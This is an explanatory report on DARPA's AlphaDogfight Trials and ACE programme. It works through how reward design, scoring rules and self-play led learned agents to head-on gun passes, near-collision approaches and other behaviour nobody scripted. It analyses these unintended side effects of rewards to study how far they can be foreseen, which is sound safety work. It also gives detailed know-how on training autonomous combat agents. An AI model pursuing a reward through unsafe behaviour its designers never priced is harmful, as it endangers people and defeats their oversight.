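# Learned air combat tactics in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials and ACE programme, and whether such tactics can be foreseen

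## The programmes, the aircraft and the question of foresight

On 20 August 2020 a computer program beat a US Air Force pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, largely with head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid human pilots to make. The pilot, publicly identified only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. The program learned the attacks through billions of practice fights; Heron Systems, the small company that developed it, had not scripted them.

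The match closed the AlphaDogfight Trials (the Trials), a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held as a precursor to its larger Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. ACE then moved programs of the same kind from the simulator to the controls of a real fighter, and tests on that aircraft continued in 2026. A way of fighting that a program learns in training, rather than from a manual, is awkward for the safety pilots, engineers, commanders and lawyers who have to answer for it. They need to know how much of it they could have foreseen.

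### Why DARPA chose the dogfight

A dogfight is air combat within visual range, in this case between two aircraft. A fighter's gun points roughly where its nose does, so the classic aim is to get behind the opponent, who then can't shoot back. Pilots learn a standard set of turns, climbs and reversals, called basic fighter manoeuvres, to reach this position or to escape an opponent who has reached it. When the aircraft approach head-on, both pilots can shoot at once, and they also risk colliding.

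BigDATAwire's *AI Enlisted for Air Combat Training* (2019) noted that there had been little close-range air combat since the Gulf War of the early 1990s, and DARPA did not expect a revival. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), which announced ACE, gives trust as the real aim. Air forces teach new fighter pilots to dogfight soon after they can take off, navigate and land, because the exercise is a "crucible" in which a pilot's performance and trust develop. DARPA wanted to put software through the same process. Dogfighting was also a practical choice, because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible, described it to Aviation Week as "a closed-world problem", one that an algorithm can learn well.

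DARPA's programme page, *ACE*, proposes a division of labour in which a human may set the overall strategy, choose the targets and pick the weapon, while the software handles the manoeuvring and the engagement tactics. To find out whether pilots would accept this arrangement, the programme flew test pilots in two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded the pilots' bodily responses, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

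Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed ACE at the time, said in DARPA's 2019 announcement that the scenarios would get harder only once pilots trusted the algorithms to handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". After the final, he told Aviation Week that he would count it a success if even a couple of pilots had seen something "intelligent and creative". These aims conflict, because a creative pilot makes moves that nobody predicted. Both can probably be met only if the software is predictable in some respects and free in others, and someone would have to specify which.

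The Trials had more modest aims. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the account from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and ran the events. The contest was meant to find out whether anyone could teach an algorithm to dogfight at all, whether firms outside the usual defence industry would take part, and whether a competition would speed up development, but not how the winning software would fight.

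### How an agent learns to fly

An older way to make an aircraft fly itself is to have experts write rules of the form "if this, then that". APL wrote several practice opponents this way. DeMay and colleagues describe one type that could slow down sharply when it detected an enemy closing from behind, so that the pursuer would overshoot. Anyone who reads the code can find this manoeuvre and see what triggers it.

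In reinforcement learning, the program that flies the aircraft, called the agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Through many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into control inputs, to collect as much reward as it can over a whole flight.

A toy case shows what follows from this. Suppose an agent starts at 13,000 feet and its designer wants it at 10,000. Each flight lasts 100 seconds, and the agent gets one point for every second it spends within 100 feet of the target height. Its score is the sum

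R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀,

where each r is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. At first the agent moves the controls at random and scores almost nothing. Now and then it blunders into the band, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led there a little more likely. Sooner or later it tries both a gentle descent that takes 60 seconds and a steep one that takes 15. The gentle descent leaves 40 seconds in the band and scores 40; the steep one scores 85. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the steep dive. The dive comes down at nearly 200 feet per second, and to stop it inside a band 200 feet deep the aircraft has to pull out at about 4 g, so that anyone aboard feels four times their normal weight. (The gentle descent needs barely more than 1 g.) The designer never asked for a violent pull-out. The designer never put a price on one either.

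In an agent like Heron's, the policy is a neural network, a large set of numbers that training tunes, and it contains no written rule such as "dive steeply" or "shoot from the front". James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that machine learning is "not fully understandable" and that no civil or military route existed for certifying learned agents in flight-critical systems, according to The War Zone's 2024 article *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The people who ran the Trials knew the general hazard of rewards. DeMay and colleagues warn that hand-written rewards, which designers add to guide an agent, often encourage behaviour that nobody intended.

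### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA (2019) announced its eight teams on 21 October 2019. They ranged from Lockheed Martin to a firm of four people. At the first trial, held at APL in Maryland on 19 November 2019, the agents could barely fly. (DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) dates this trial to October, but DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory hosted it, give the exact day, and Aviation Week also gives November.) By the second trial, on 28 January 2020, DARPA's pilots thought they recognised basic fighter manoeuvres. In both trials the agents flew against APL's own programs. The pandemic then delayed the final, which made room for an extra round in May, where the teams' agents flew against each other for the first time. The final ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020 and ended with Banger's match.

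ACE tested its agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its flight controls can imitate the handling of other aircraft, which made it a useful testbed long before work on dogfighting software began. For ACE, engineers added a compartment in the flight controls where an agent can send commands as if to a simulated aircraft. The War Zone reports that Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the jet called this a "sandbox for autonomy". A safety pilot sits on board and can disconnect the agent at any time. DARPA had planned to fly small-scale drones first, but the X-62A let it skip that stage and, by DARPA's estimate, save a year or more.

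Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated adversaries. Four organisations supplied them: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems the year before. In September 2023 the aircraft fought a crewed F-16 for the first time, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The military did not say who won. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) quotes the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, who said that anyone who sees only a dogfighting aircraft has missed the point, because dogfighting was "the problem to solve" and the lessons apply to any task for an autonomous system.

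The tests of April 2026 partly bear him out, since they were not dogfights. In a series code-named HAVE HEAT, an agent used data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A to intercept a live T-38 jet, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. An intercept ends when the aircraft reaches a good position to attack, so it uses fewer of an agent's tactics than a dogfight does. The tests were new in using noisy data from a real sensor. Such test aircraft usually work from simulated sensor data, which are far cleaner, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains. By July 2026 an agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, and Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme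 manager, still spoke of "many hard questions" about the trustworthiness of combat AI in DARPA (2026).

The agents that flew in 2023 and 2026 were different from the one that beat Banger in the 2020 final. Other developers contributed, and engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the flights of 2022 and 2023. The 2020 final is therefore good evidence of how training can produce a tactic, but poor evidence of how the later agents fight.

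### Surprising, unsafe, unlawful

Here, an emergent tactic is a repeatable way of fighting that arose in training and that nobody programmed. It need not look strange. If a learned agent began slowing sharply whenever a pursuer closed in, that manoeuvre would be emergent, even though an observer could not distinguish it from the one APL's engineers wrote by hand, which is not emergent. Much of what had emerged by January 2020 resembled the tactics taught in flying schools.

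An emergent tactic need not surprise anyone, and whether it does depends on who is asked and when. Viewers who tuned in for the human match may well have found the head-on attacks astonishing, but Heron's developers had already seen their agent beat Lockheed Martin's that way earlier the same day.

US training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and limit gun attacks to angles of no more than 135 degrees from the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. The simulation enforced neither limit, and Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke them. The rules exist to prevent deaths in training and would not apply in real air combat. Banger said that in a war he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". The risk of collision is the same in war, but a commander may be willing to accept it, especially with no one on board.

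Neither of those limits is part of the law of armed conflict, which governs whom and what a force may attack and by what means. A pilot who fires head-on at an enemy fighter breaks a training rule, but that alone does not make the shot unlawful. Before using a new weapon, means or method of warfare, a state carries out a legal review to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

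In practice, the answers can differ for the same behaviour. In the earlier trials, Heron's agents flew below the minimum permitted altitude almost half the time when on the defensive. This would be extremely unsafe in a real aircraft, but after the first few occasions it surprised nobody, and Heron made eliminating it the main goal for the final. If an agent made a textbook attack from behind on a civilian airliner, the manoeuvre would be familiar and would endanger no friendly aircraft, but the attack would be unlawful. The Trials could not have shown a failure of this kind, because the simulation contained only two aircraft, and they were enemies.

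### What there is to foresee

A behaviour or effect is foreseeable if a competent person, with the information available before use, could have expected it. Surprise depends on what people actually expected, so a careless team can be surprised by something foreseeable.

"Before use" can mean before training or after it. Before training, a prediction can draw only on the reward, the simulator and general knowledge of similar agents. After training, one can also watch the agent fly. The rules of the Trials barred agents from learning during an event, so the policy that met Banger was fixed, and Heron could have run it beforehand as often as it liked, though not against the human pilot.

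A type of behaviour is easier to foresee than an exact sequence of actions. Heron's agent issued about ten control commands a second, or some 600 a minute, each dependent on what the opponent had just done. Nobody could have written that sequence down in advance, and it is hard to think why anybody would need to. In the toy case above, however, a person could have worked out by hand from the scoring formula that the agent would dive steeply, without knowing exactly when it would begin to pull out. "This agent will seek a gun attack from the front" is the same kind of prediction, and it is enough to tell a test pilot what to guard against.

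An agent's effects do not simply follow from its type of behaviour, and are sometimes easier to predict. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict with some confidence who will win. Likewise, an engineer who can guarantee that two aircraft will stay at least 500 feet apart does not need to know which way either will turn. But an effect can also depend on facts outside the agent and its reward. Banger said that years of obeying the training rules had made him uncomfortable putting his aircraft where it might hit something, or taking the high-angle shot himself, and that the agent benefited from this in its head-on attacks. To foresee this effect, Heron would have had to study how the Air Force trains its pilots.

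## How the simulated dogfight was scored

The rules of the simulated fight were easier to study than Banger's habits because APL had to write them as code before any agent could train. They specified what the aircraft could do, what each side knew, what counted as a hit and when a fight ended. A reader can work out most of the case for the head-on gun attack from these rules by hand.

### The aircraft and what each side knew

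*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope et al., 2021) gives the fullest public description of the environment in which the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, trained its agent. Both sides flew the same F-16, simulated in JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft moves from the forces acting on it. The model covers movement along three axes and rotation about three, so the simulated jet has to bank, pull and lose speed in a turn much as a real one does. Many earlier studies had simplified how the aircraft was flown, including one in which the agent chose from 15 ready-made manoeuvres. In the Trials, Lockheed Martin's agent controlled the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle directly, with up to 50 inputs per simulated second.

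The agent received its own position, speed, attitude (which way the aircraft is pointing and tilting), fuel, thrust and remaining health. It also received the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health. These numbers were exact because the simulator added no sensor noise. A pilot in a real dogfight, by contrast, can lose sight of the other aircraft and has to judge its speed by eye.

APL tried to give Banger the same information as the agent. DeMay and colleagues report that his virtual-reality headset showed range, closing speed and both aircraft's health. Pope and colleagues add that an icon pointed towards the opponent whenever it was out of view, and that his whole view flashed red when he was hit. This was more information than a real cockpit would give him, but he still had to read gauges and move a stick by hand, while the agent computed its control inputs directly from the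 numbers.

### How a fight ended

Each aircraft started with a health of 1. The fight ended when one or both aircraft reached zero health, or after 300 seconds, when it was declared a draw regardless of damage. An aircraft lost health while its opponent held it in the weapons engagement zone, a narrow cone ahead of the opponent's nose. It lost the fight immediately if it dropped below 1,000 feet. Pilots call such a floor the hard deck, and in US Navy training it is usually 5,000 feet above the ground, according to The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*.

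In practice, gunfire within the cone decided nearly all fights. Pope and colleagues tested successive versions of their agent against three of their own opponents. The last version they list won 184 of these fights, 178 by gunfire and 6 because the opponent flew below the minimum altitude.

The simulator also returned a reward that, unlike the plain win-or-lose rule, depended on how much damage the opponent suffered and how early. If the agent's own damage stayed below 1, the reward was the average over the full 300 seconds of D(t), the damage the opponent had suffered by time t. If the agent was destroyed, the reward was zero.

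This reward favours early damage over late damage, because early damage counts towards the average for longer. If an agent destroys its opponent all at once after 10 seconds, and D stays at 1 from then on, the reward is 290/300, or about 0.97. The same kill after 200 seconds gives 0.33. Damage to the agent itself doesn't lower the reward unless it is fatal. An agent that wins with a hundredth of its health left scores as well as one that wins undamaged, though an air force would prefer the undamaged aircraft. The simulator came with this reward, but teams could train on rewards of their own design, as Lockheed Martin's team did.

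The starting positions also affected which shots were available. On the second day of the final, some fights began with one side at an advantage, but the knockout rounds and the match against Banger began from neutral positions. Hunt writes in *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* that in Banger's match the two aircraft approached each other head-on, at high subsonic speed and medium altitude, and were then free to manoeuvre. Each side's first chance to shoot was therefore from the front.

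### The cone and the damage formula

No bullets flew in the Trials. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from its nose. (Aviation Week gives 1 degree, which appears to be the same cone measured from its centre line to its edge.) At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500.

Damage per second was 0.2 at 2,500 feet, 0.6 at 1,500 feet and 1.0 at 500 feet, so one second of steady aim at 500 feet destroyed an undamaged opponent. Closer than that, the damage dropped to zero.

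To win, an agent had to hold its aim on the opponent or regain it several times. Each step of the simulation lasted a fiftieth of a second, and even at 500 feet, aiming at the opponent for one step removed only 2% of its health. Hunt writes that the first side to point its nose at the other within 3,000 feet won, which omits the need for sustained or repeated aim.

The damage formula depended on distance and on where the attacker's nose pointed, but not on which side of the target the attacker was on. A shot from dead ahead therefore did the same damage as a shot from behind at the same distance.

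### What one head-on pass is worth

Pope and colleagues give the formula but do not work out what it implies for a head-on pass. The arithmetic is short. Suppose that two aircraft fly straight at each other, that the distance between them shrinks at a steady v feet per second, and that one of them keeps the other in its cone all the way from 3,000 feet to 500. The pass takes 2500/v seconds. Over that time the damage rate climbs evenly from 0 to 1, so its average is one half. The total damage is therefore

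½ × 2500/v = 1250/v.

If each aircraft flies at 750 feet per second, about 510 miles per hour, then v is 1,500 and the damage is 0.83. One pass of 1.7 seconds would therefore remove five-sixths of the opponent's health, and a second pass would remove the rest in less than a second of good aim.

Slower passes do more damage. A perfect pass does 0.69 damage at a closing speed of 1,800 feet per second. At 1,250 feet per second it does 1, which is enough to kill. Fighters lose speed when they turn hard, so later passes may well be slower than the first.

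An attacker who sits 1,500 feet behind the target and keeps it in the cone does damage at a steady 0.6 per second, so the same 1.7 seconds of fire does damage of 1.0 and destroys the target. This classic position does more damage per second than the head-on pass, but it is harder to reach. An attacker may need many turns to get behind a competent opponent, and may never manage it, whereas the head-on pass is available within seconds of the start. The formula doesn't favour a frontal attack, but it doesn't discourage one either, and the neutral start and the premium on early damage make one attractive.

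### Why aim decides who gains

A head-on pass favours only the side that aims better, because the opponent can shoot too. If both aircraft aim perfectly at a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, each loses 0.83 and neither gains an advantage. At 1,250 feet per second or less, both are destroyed.

Aiming was hard because the cone was narrow. It reached only about 52 feet to either side of its centre line at a range of 3,000 feet, and 9 feet at a range of 500 feet. The table shows how the target area shrinks and the damage grows during a pass at 1,500 feet per second.

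| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Reach of the cone to either side (feet) | Damage done so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 44 | 0.03 |
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 26 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 17 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 9 | 0.83 |

The last 500 feet of the pass take a third of a second and account for 0.30 of damage, nine times as much as the first 500. The cone is also narrowest there. If one aircraft holds its aim throughout and the other loses it at 1,000 feet, the first finishes with 0.47 of its health and the second with 0.17. Both would have finished with 0.17 if the second had also held its aim.

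Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, gave Aviation Week much the same explanation of his agent's wins over Lockheed Martin's. He said both aircraft would be nose-on and doing damage, and Heron's gained its advantage in the fractions of a second when the other let it slip out of the cone. He credited this to smooth control. Heron's agent issued about ten commands a second, while many rivals seemed to use the full 50. To keep the opponent in the cone at that rate, it had to predict its own path about three seconds ahead. At 1,500 feet per second, it had time for about 17 commands in a whole pass.

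Pope and colleagues report that in most of those fights their agent did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and that Heron's agent was left with very little health. This is roughly what the formula implies for two accurate agents that meet at 1,250 feet per second or a little less.

A different weapon zone would have rewarded different tactics. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also models a cannon as a region of space, but its region is 3.5 kilometres long and 8 degrees wide, and a target inside it has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each simulation step. If a step lasts a hundredth of a second, as it does in the flight model, the target has a 96% chance of being destroyed within two hundredths of a second. Under that rule, pointing first matters far more than holding a steady aim. Two aircraft that met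 head-on would enter each other's zones at nearly the same moment and would probably both be destroyed. Both simulations use the JSBSim flight model, so the difference comes from the weapon rather than the aerodynamics.

### What the simulation left out

The Trials' designers simplified on purpose, and some of the simplifications helped the head-on pass much more than others.

The most important omission is probably collision. Pope and colleagues name only two ways to lose, gunfire and the minimum altitude, so by their account flying into the opponent carried no penalty. The training rules that keep real aircraft apart were also absent. A good head-on shot puts the two aircraft very nearly on a collision course. An aircraft that flies straight, with its nose along its path, and still has the opponent in its cone at 500 feet will pass within about 9 feet of the opponent's centre unless one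 of them turns. At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, they have a third of a second left. Even an instant 9 g pull would move an aircraft only 16 feet sideways in that time, and an F-16 is about 33 feet across the wings. (In a hard turn the nose points several degrees away from the flight path, so real passes could be somewhat wider.) A pilot would have to break off well before 500 feet and give up the most damaging part of the pass. A successful shot would also leave wreckage straight ahead.

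DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the Trials' "unrealistic characteristics". It helps every kind of attack, but especially the head-on pass. An attacker behind a target has time to notice an error and correct it, while the opportunity in a head-on pass lasts under two seconds. At 500 feet, an error of 9 feet in the opponent's position is enough to waste that opportunity.

The Trials also replaced the gun with a cone that acted instantly, like a beam. A real shell takes time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of the target, which is called lead. In his War Zone article, the Navy squadron commander explains that a pilot must continuously solve for range, lead and the plane in which the target is moving. He says a head-on pass would leave about three seconds to do this while also trying not to hit the other aircraft, and he rates the shot as poor even without the training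 rules. The cone removed the need for lead. This helped crossing shots from the side most, since a target coming straight down the nose needs little lead, but it also made a frontal shot far more certain than a burst from a real gun.

Nobody had to pull a trigger, because an aircraft inside its opponent's cone took damage automatically. Aviation Week reports that the teams therefore didn't have to teach an agent when to fire, a task for which Bell said the data were "really sparse". An agent that doesn't decide when to fire can't fire late, which helps most when an opportunity is brief. Ammunition also seems to have been unlimited, since the variables that Pope and colleagues list for the simulation include fuel and health but no count of rounds. This probably mattered less than the automatic firing. Real fighters carry enough rounds for a few seconds of firing, which would cover a pass or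 two, though not a long series of speculative shots from 3,000 feet.

Some omissions favoured the human, or neither side. Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the strain of hard turns. In the fifth fight both aircraft circled for a long time at 9 g; the Navy commander, who once held that load for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, says he went home afterwards and took a nap. Hunt adds that the simulation had no missiles, radar, wingmen or rules of engagement. Missiles might have decided the fight before the aircraft came within 3,000 feet of each other, though it is hard to say which side would have won. The lack of wingmen more clearly helped the agent. In Hunt's judgement, it took account of only the next 5 to 10 seconds, which would have made it vulnerable to a second enemy aircraft.

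## How the agents learned to fight

The scoring rules made a head-on pass attractive, but an agent at the start of training could not have flown one. It would have caught the opponent in its cone so rarely that it would have learned nothing from most of its early fights. DeMay and colleagues describe two remedies for such infrequent scoring. Designers can reward the agent for intermediate achievements (reward shaping) or start it on easier tasks (curriculum learning). They also have to choose its opponents, which affects its tactics too.

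### Practice against earlier versions

APL trained the best of its practice opponents in a system called the Coliseum, which grew out of a research project begun in 2018. The system uses self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. It keeps a store of earlier versions of the agent, which no longer learn. The newest version trains by fighting opponents from the store, and the system periodically calculates its win ratio. Once the ratio reaches a set level, the system copies the agent into the store, raises the version number and repeats the process. The strongest opponent available is therefore usually a recent copy of the agent.

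The Coliseum is more likely to pick opponents with high Elo ratings, though it still picks weaker ones. Arpad Elo devised the rating for chess players, and it rises with wins and falls with defeats. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 200 points above another should score about 76% in games between them. According to DeMay and colleagues, varied opponents of similar skill keep the agent improving and prevent overfitting, which here means learning tricks that work against one opponent but fail against the rest.

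Rock, paper, scissors shows why the old agents have to stay in the store. Suppose an agent always plays rock and trains only against its latest copy. The next version learns paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the one before, but after three rounds the agent is back to playing rock. An agent that has to beat the whole store can't get stuck in this cycle. *AgilePE* (2026), which trained drones to pursue and evade each other in simulation, reports that plain self-play collapsed onto narrow strategies, and that past versions were brought back as opponents to overcome this.

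APL combined self-play with a curriculum. Whenever the agent reached a set win ratio, the Coliseum moved the task one step closer to the full dogfight. A simple sequence might start with an opponent that flies straight and level, like APL's crudest practice program, then move to one that turns, and then to one that fights back. Before the first trial, APL also gave the eight teams its practice opponents to train against.

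Because the agent learns from its opponents, the reward alone doesn't determine how it will behave. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) trained racing drones mainly by rewarding them for passing the gates and completing the course ahead of a rival. The drones learned to block each other, though nobody had specified this. One agent averaged 5.9 metres per second against a live opponent but 5.3 after the opponent had crashed and could no longer take the remaining rewards, so watching it fly alone would have led someone to underestimate its racing speed.

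### What reward shaping buys

In a dogfight, a designer who shapes the reward might give the agent a small reward whenever its nose points near the opponent, long before it scores a hit. According to DeMay and colleagues, shaping risks unintended behaviour and also limits an agent's ability to find the best policy, because the developer has already written part of the solution. If a team rewards its agent for getting behind the opponent, but the rules favour an attack from the front, the agent may never find that attack. DeMay and colleagues think that a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary.

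How much reward shaping helps seems to depend on how long a team can train. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results with and without shaping in an online strategy game. In earlier work on the previous best program, self-play without shaping settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and the shaped agent won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one. The newer agent learned from wins and losses alone and still reached superhuman play, after far more training. In a side-by-side test, shaped agents led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48, which on the chess scale is a drop from about 70% of the points to about 63%. These figures won't carry over to dogfighting, but teams with a year to prepare had an obvious reason to shape their rewards.

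### Three policies and a selector

Lockheed Martin's team relied heavily on reward shaping. Its agent, PHANG-MAN, is the best documented of the eight agents because Pope and colleagues published its design, rewards and test results.

The agent learned through soft actor-critic, a method that trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given control input in a given situation. As the agent flies, the system stores each step in a memory of up to five million steps. It repeatedly draws a batch of 256, corrects the critic's estimates using the rewards received, and shifts the actor towards inputs with higher estimated reward.

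The word "soft" refers to a bonus for variety. Instead of the reward r alone, training maximises the expected sum of

r + αH,

where H (the entropy) measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and α sets the weight of the bonus. Where one input is clearly best, the lost reward outweighs the bonus and the agent settles on that input. Where nothing pays much, the bonus keeps it experimenting.

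The discount applied to later rewards also affects tactics. In PHANG-MAN's training, each step of delay multiplied a reward's weight by 0.99, and the policies that flew the aircraft acted 50 times a second. A reward one second away therefore counted about 60% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away about 8%. A head-on pass brings a reward within two seconds, while getting behind a competent opponent can take far longer. With this discount, an agent would have little incentive to work its way behind an opponent unless it was also rewarded along the way.

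Pope and colleagues based those rewards mostly on distance and two angles. The track angle is measured between the agent's nose and the line to the centre of the opponent, so it is zero when the agent points straight at its target. The adverse angle is measured between the opponent's tail and the line from the opponent to the agent, so it is zero when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees when it is directly in front. Both angles are close to zero in the classic attack from behind, while in a head-on attack the track angle is close to zero and the adverse angle is close to 180 degrees. The 135-degree limit in the training rules applies to the adverse angle.

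PHANG-MAN contains three low-level policies, each able to fly a whole fight alone. The control zone policy flies towards a position behind the opponent that makes escape almost impossible. Retired fighter pilots helped design its reward. The other two, the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter, aim for gun hits. All three use the same observations, network design and learning method, but differ in their starting positions and in the following rewards.

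| Reward or penalty | Control zone | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for being behind the opponent with the nose on it; penalty for the reverse | Yes | No | No |
| Reward for closing in while pursuing; penalty for closing in while pursued | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for pointing away from the opponent, whatever side the agent is on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for own gun hits | Yes | Yes, larger at close range | Yes, equal at all ranges |
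| Penalty for the opponent's gun hits | Yes | Yes, larger at close range | Yes, equal at all ranges |
| Penalty for flying too low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for flying too close while pursuing | Yes | No | No |

In the later, longer version of the paper, the printed signs of three reward equations contradict the descriptions in the text. The table follows the descriptions, which are almost certainly right, because the printed signs would have trained the opposite behaviour.

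A fourth network, the policy selector, decides ten times a second which of the three policies flies the aircraft. The team froze the policies before training the selector so that they wouldn't change while it learned to choose among them. The selector's reward resembled the damage formula, with a continuous reward based on the track angle because hits were rare. It learned to mix the policies differently for different opponents. It did at least as well as the best single policy against any one opponent, and clearly better than any single policy across several opponents.

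### Reading the tactic from the reward

Anyone with this table could have predicted a good deal about how the shooters would fight. A conservative shooter 1,500 feet from its opponent, with its nose exactly on target, gets no penalty for pointing away and the same reward for a hit, with a weight of 3, whether it is behind the opponent, to the side or in front. The positions differ only in whether the opponent can shoot back. When the shooter is in front, the opponent can, and its hits carry a weight of −3, so two equally good shots cancel out. If the shooter aims better, it comes out ahead.

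A shooter therefore does best from behind, where the opponent can't fire back, but it earns nothing for the turns needed to get there. Rewards five seconds away are worth so little that it should learn to shoot from wherever it first gets the chance. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters did learn to attack from all sides, including head-on, and they also attribute this to the lack of a reward for getting behind the opponent.

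One can also predict from the table how the two shooters would differ. The aggressive one earned more at short range, so one would expect it to close in. It took the most damaging shots even when they left it open to a counterattack, and on defence it worked harder to avoid close shots than distant ones. The conservative shooter earned the same at any range and was willing to hold a position that scored slowly. It evaded distant fire as sharply as close fire, so it was the more energetic of the two on defence.

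A safety engineer would care most about the last row. Pope and colleagues added the penalty for flying too close so that the control zone policy would not overshoot an aircraft it was chasing. The penalty applied only over a range of adverse angles that matched a pursuit. None of the three policies was penalised for coming within a few feet of an opponent head-on, and the aggressive shooter received more reward the closer it came, at least over most of the approach. An engineer could have foreseen from the reward alone that the agent would fly dangerously close passes.

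The comparison between the policies is nearly a controlled experiment, but their practice fights began differently. The control zone policy began half of its fights from random positions. The shooters began all of theirs with one aircraft already inside the other's cone, so they had much more practice at shooting than at reaching a good position. This may partly explain why they favoured frontal shots, and the published results can't separate its effect from that of the reward. The team also designed the aggressive shooter to take aggressive shots from the side and the front. PHANG-MAN's head-on attacks therefore show that engineers can steer an agent towards a tactic by choosing its reward, not that they can foresee a tactic they didn't intend.

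In the final against Heron, PHANG-MAN surprised the same engineers by breaking off its attacks inside 800 feet, where the damage formula gave the highest values, to get a better position for the next pass. Pope and colleagues suspect it did so because they had multiplied each aircraft's health by ten as a training shortcut. The arithmetic supports this. A perfect head-on pass at a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second does 0.83 damage, which nearly destroys an aircraft with a health of 1. Against a health of 10, the agent would need slightly more than 12 perfect passes, so its position for the next pass mattered more than the last few hundred feet of the present one. The gun reward may also have contributed, since one of its printed formulas gives less reward as the range falls below 1,000 feet.

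The team also did not pass the opponent's health to the agent's networks, so PHANG-MAN could not directly tell an undamaged opponent from one that a single hit would finish. Pope and colleagues say that they had inadvertently trained it to give away near-victories. The training set-up made this easy to foresee, but only if someone asked how a change made to help learning would affect tactics once the health went back to normal.

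### How the versions compared

Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of the full agent in 100 fights against each of three opponents: the first version of PHANG-MAN, the conservative shooter and the aggressive shooter. They subtracted losses from wins. Five of the versions show the main changes.

| Version | Main features | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early control zone policy and conservative shooter | 157 | 105 | 52 |
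| 7 | All three policies | 181 | 70 | 111 |
| 9b (entered in the final) | As version 7, with truncated inputs and outputs | 191 | 57 | 134 |
| 10 | Selector trained on gun hits alone | 150 | 59 | 91 |
| 11b | Track-angle and altitude terms restored | 184 | 58 | 126 |

(Truncating the numbers guarded against small rounding differences between graphics processors.)

The improvement from 52 to 134 is too large to be luck. But if the fights were independent, two equally good versions could easily differ by 20 in the last column by chance alone, so 134 and 126 are effectively tied.

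Version 10, in which the team trained the selector on gun hits alone, is the most informative about reward shaping. The margin fell from 134 to 91, mostly against the conservative shooter. When the team restored the steady reward terms, the margin recovered to 126. The team also changed other things between these versions, including how long it trained the control zone policy and, for version 11b, the starting positions. Still, the pattern fits what DeMay and colleagues and the Generals.io developers say about rare rewards. An agent with limited training time learns faster when it also receives rewards between hits.

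The team had built all three opponents, and two of them were policies inside PHANG-MAN. Good results against them showed that the selector had learned to handle familiar styles, but were weaker evidence of how it would do against an agent that kept shooting inside 800 feet.

### What is known of Heron's training

Heron built its agent, Falco, without a hierarchy of this kind. The company's vice president, Brett Darcey, said that Heron used reinforcement learning for everything from controlling the aircraft to tactical decisions, while rivals used expert rules or mixed designs (quoted by Host in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*). Falco was also model-free, meaning it did not use an explicit model to predict the future state of either aircraft. Bell, the lead developer, told Aviation Week that a bad model would have made the agent worse.

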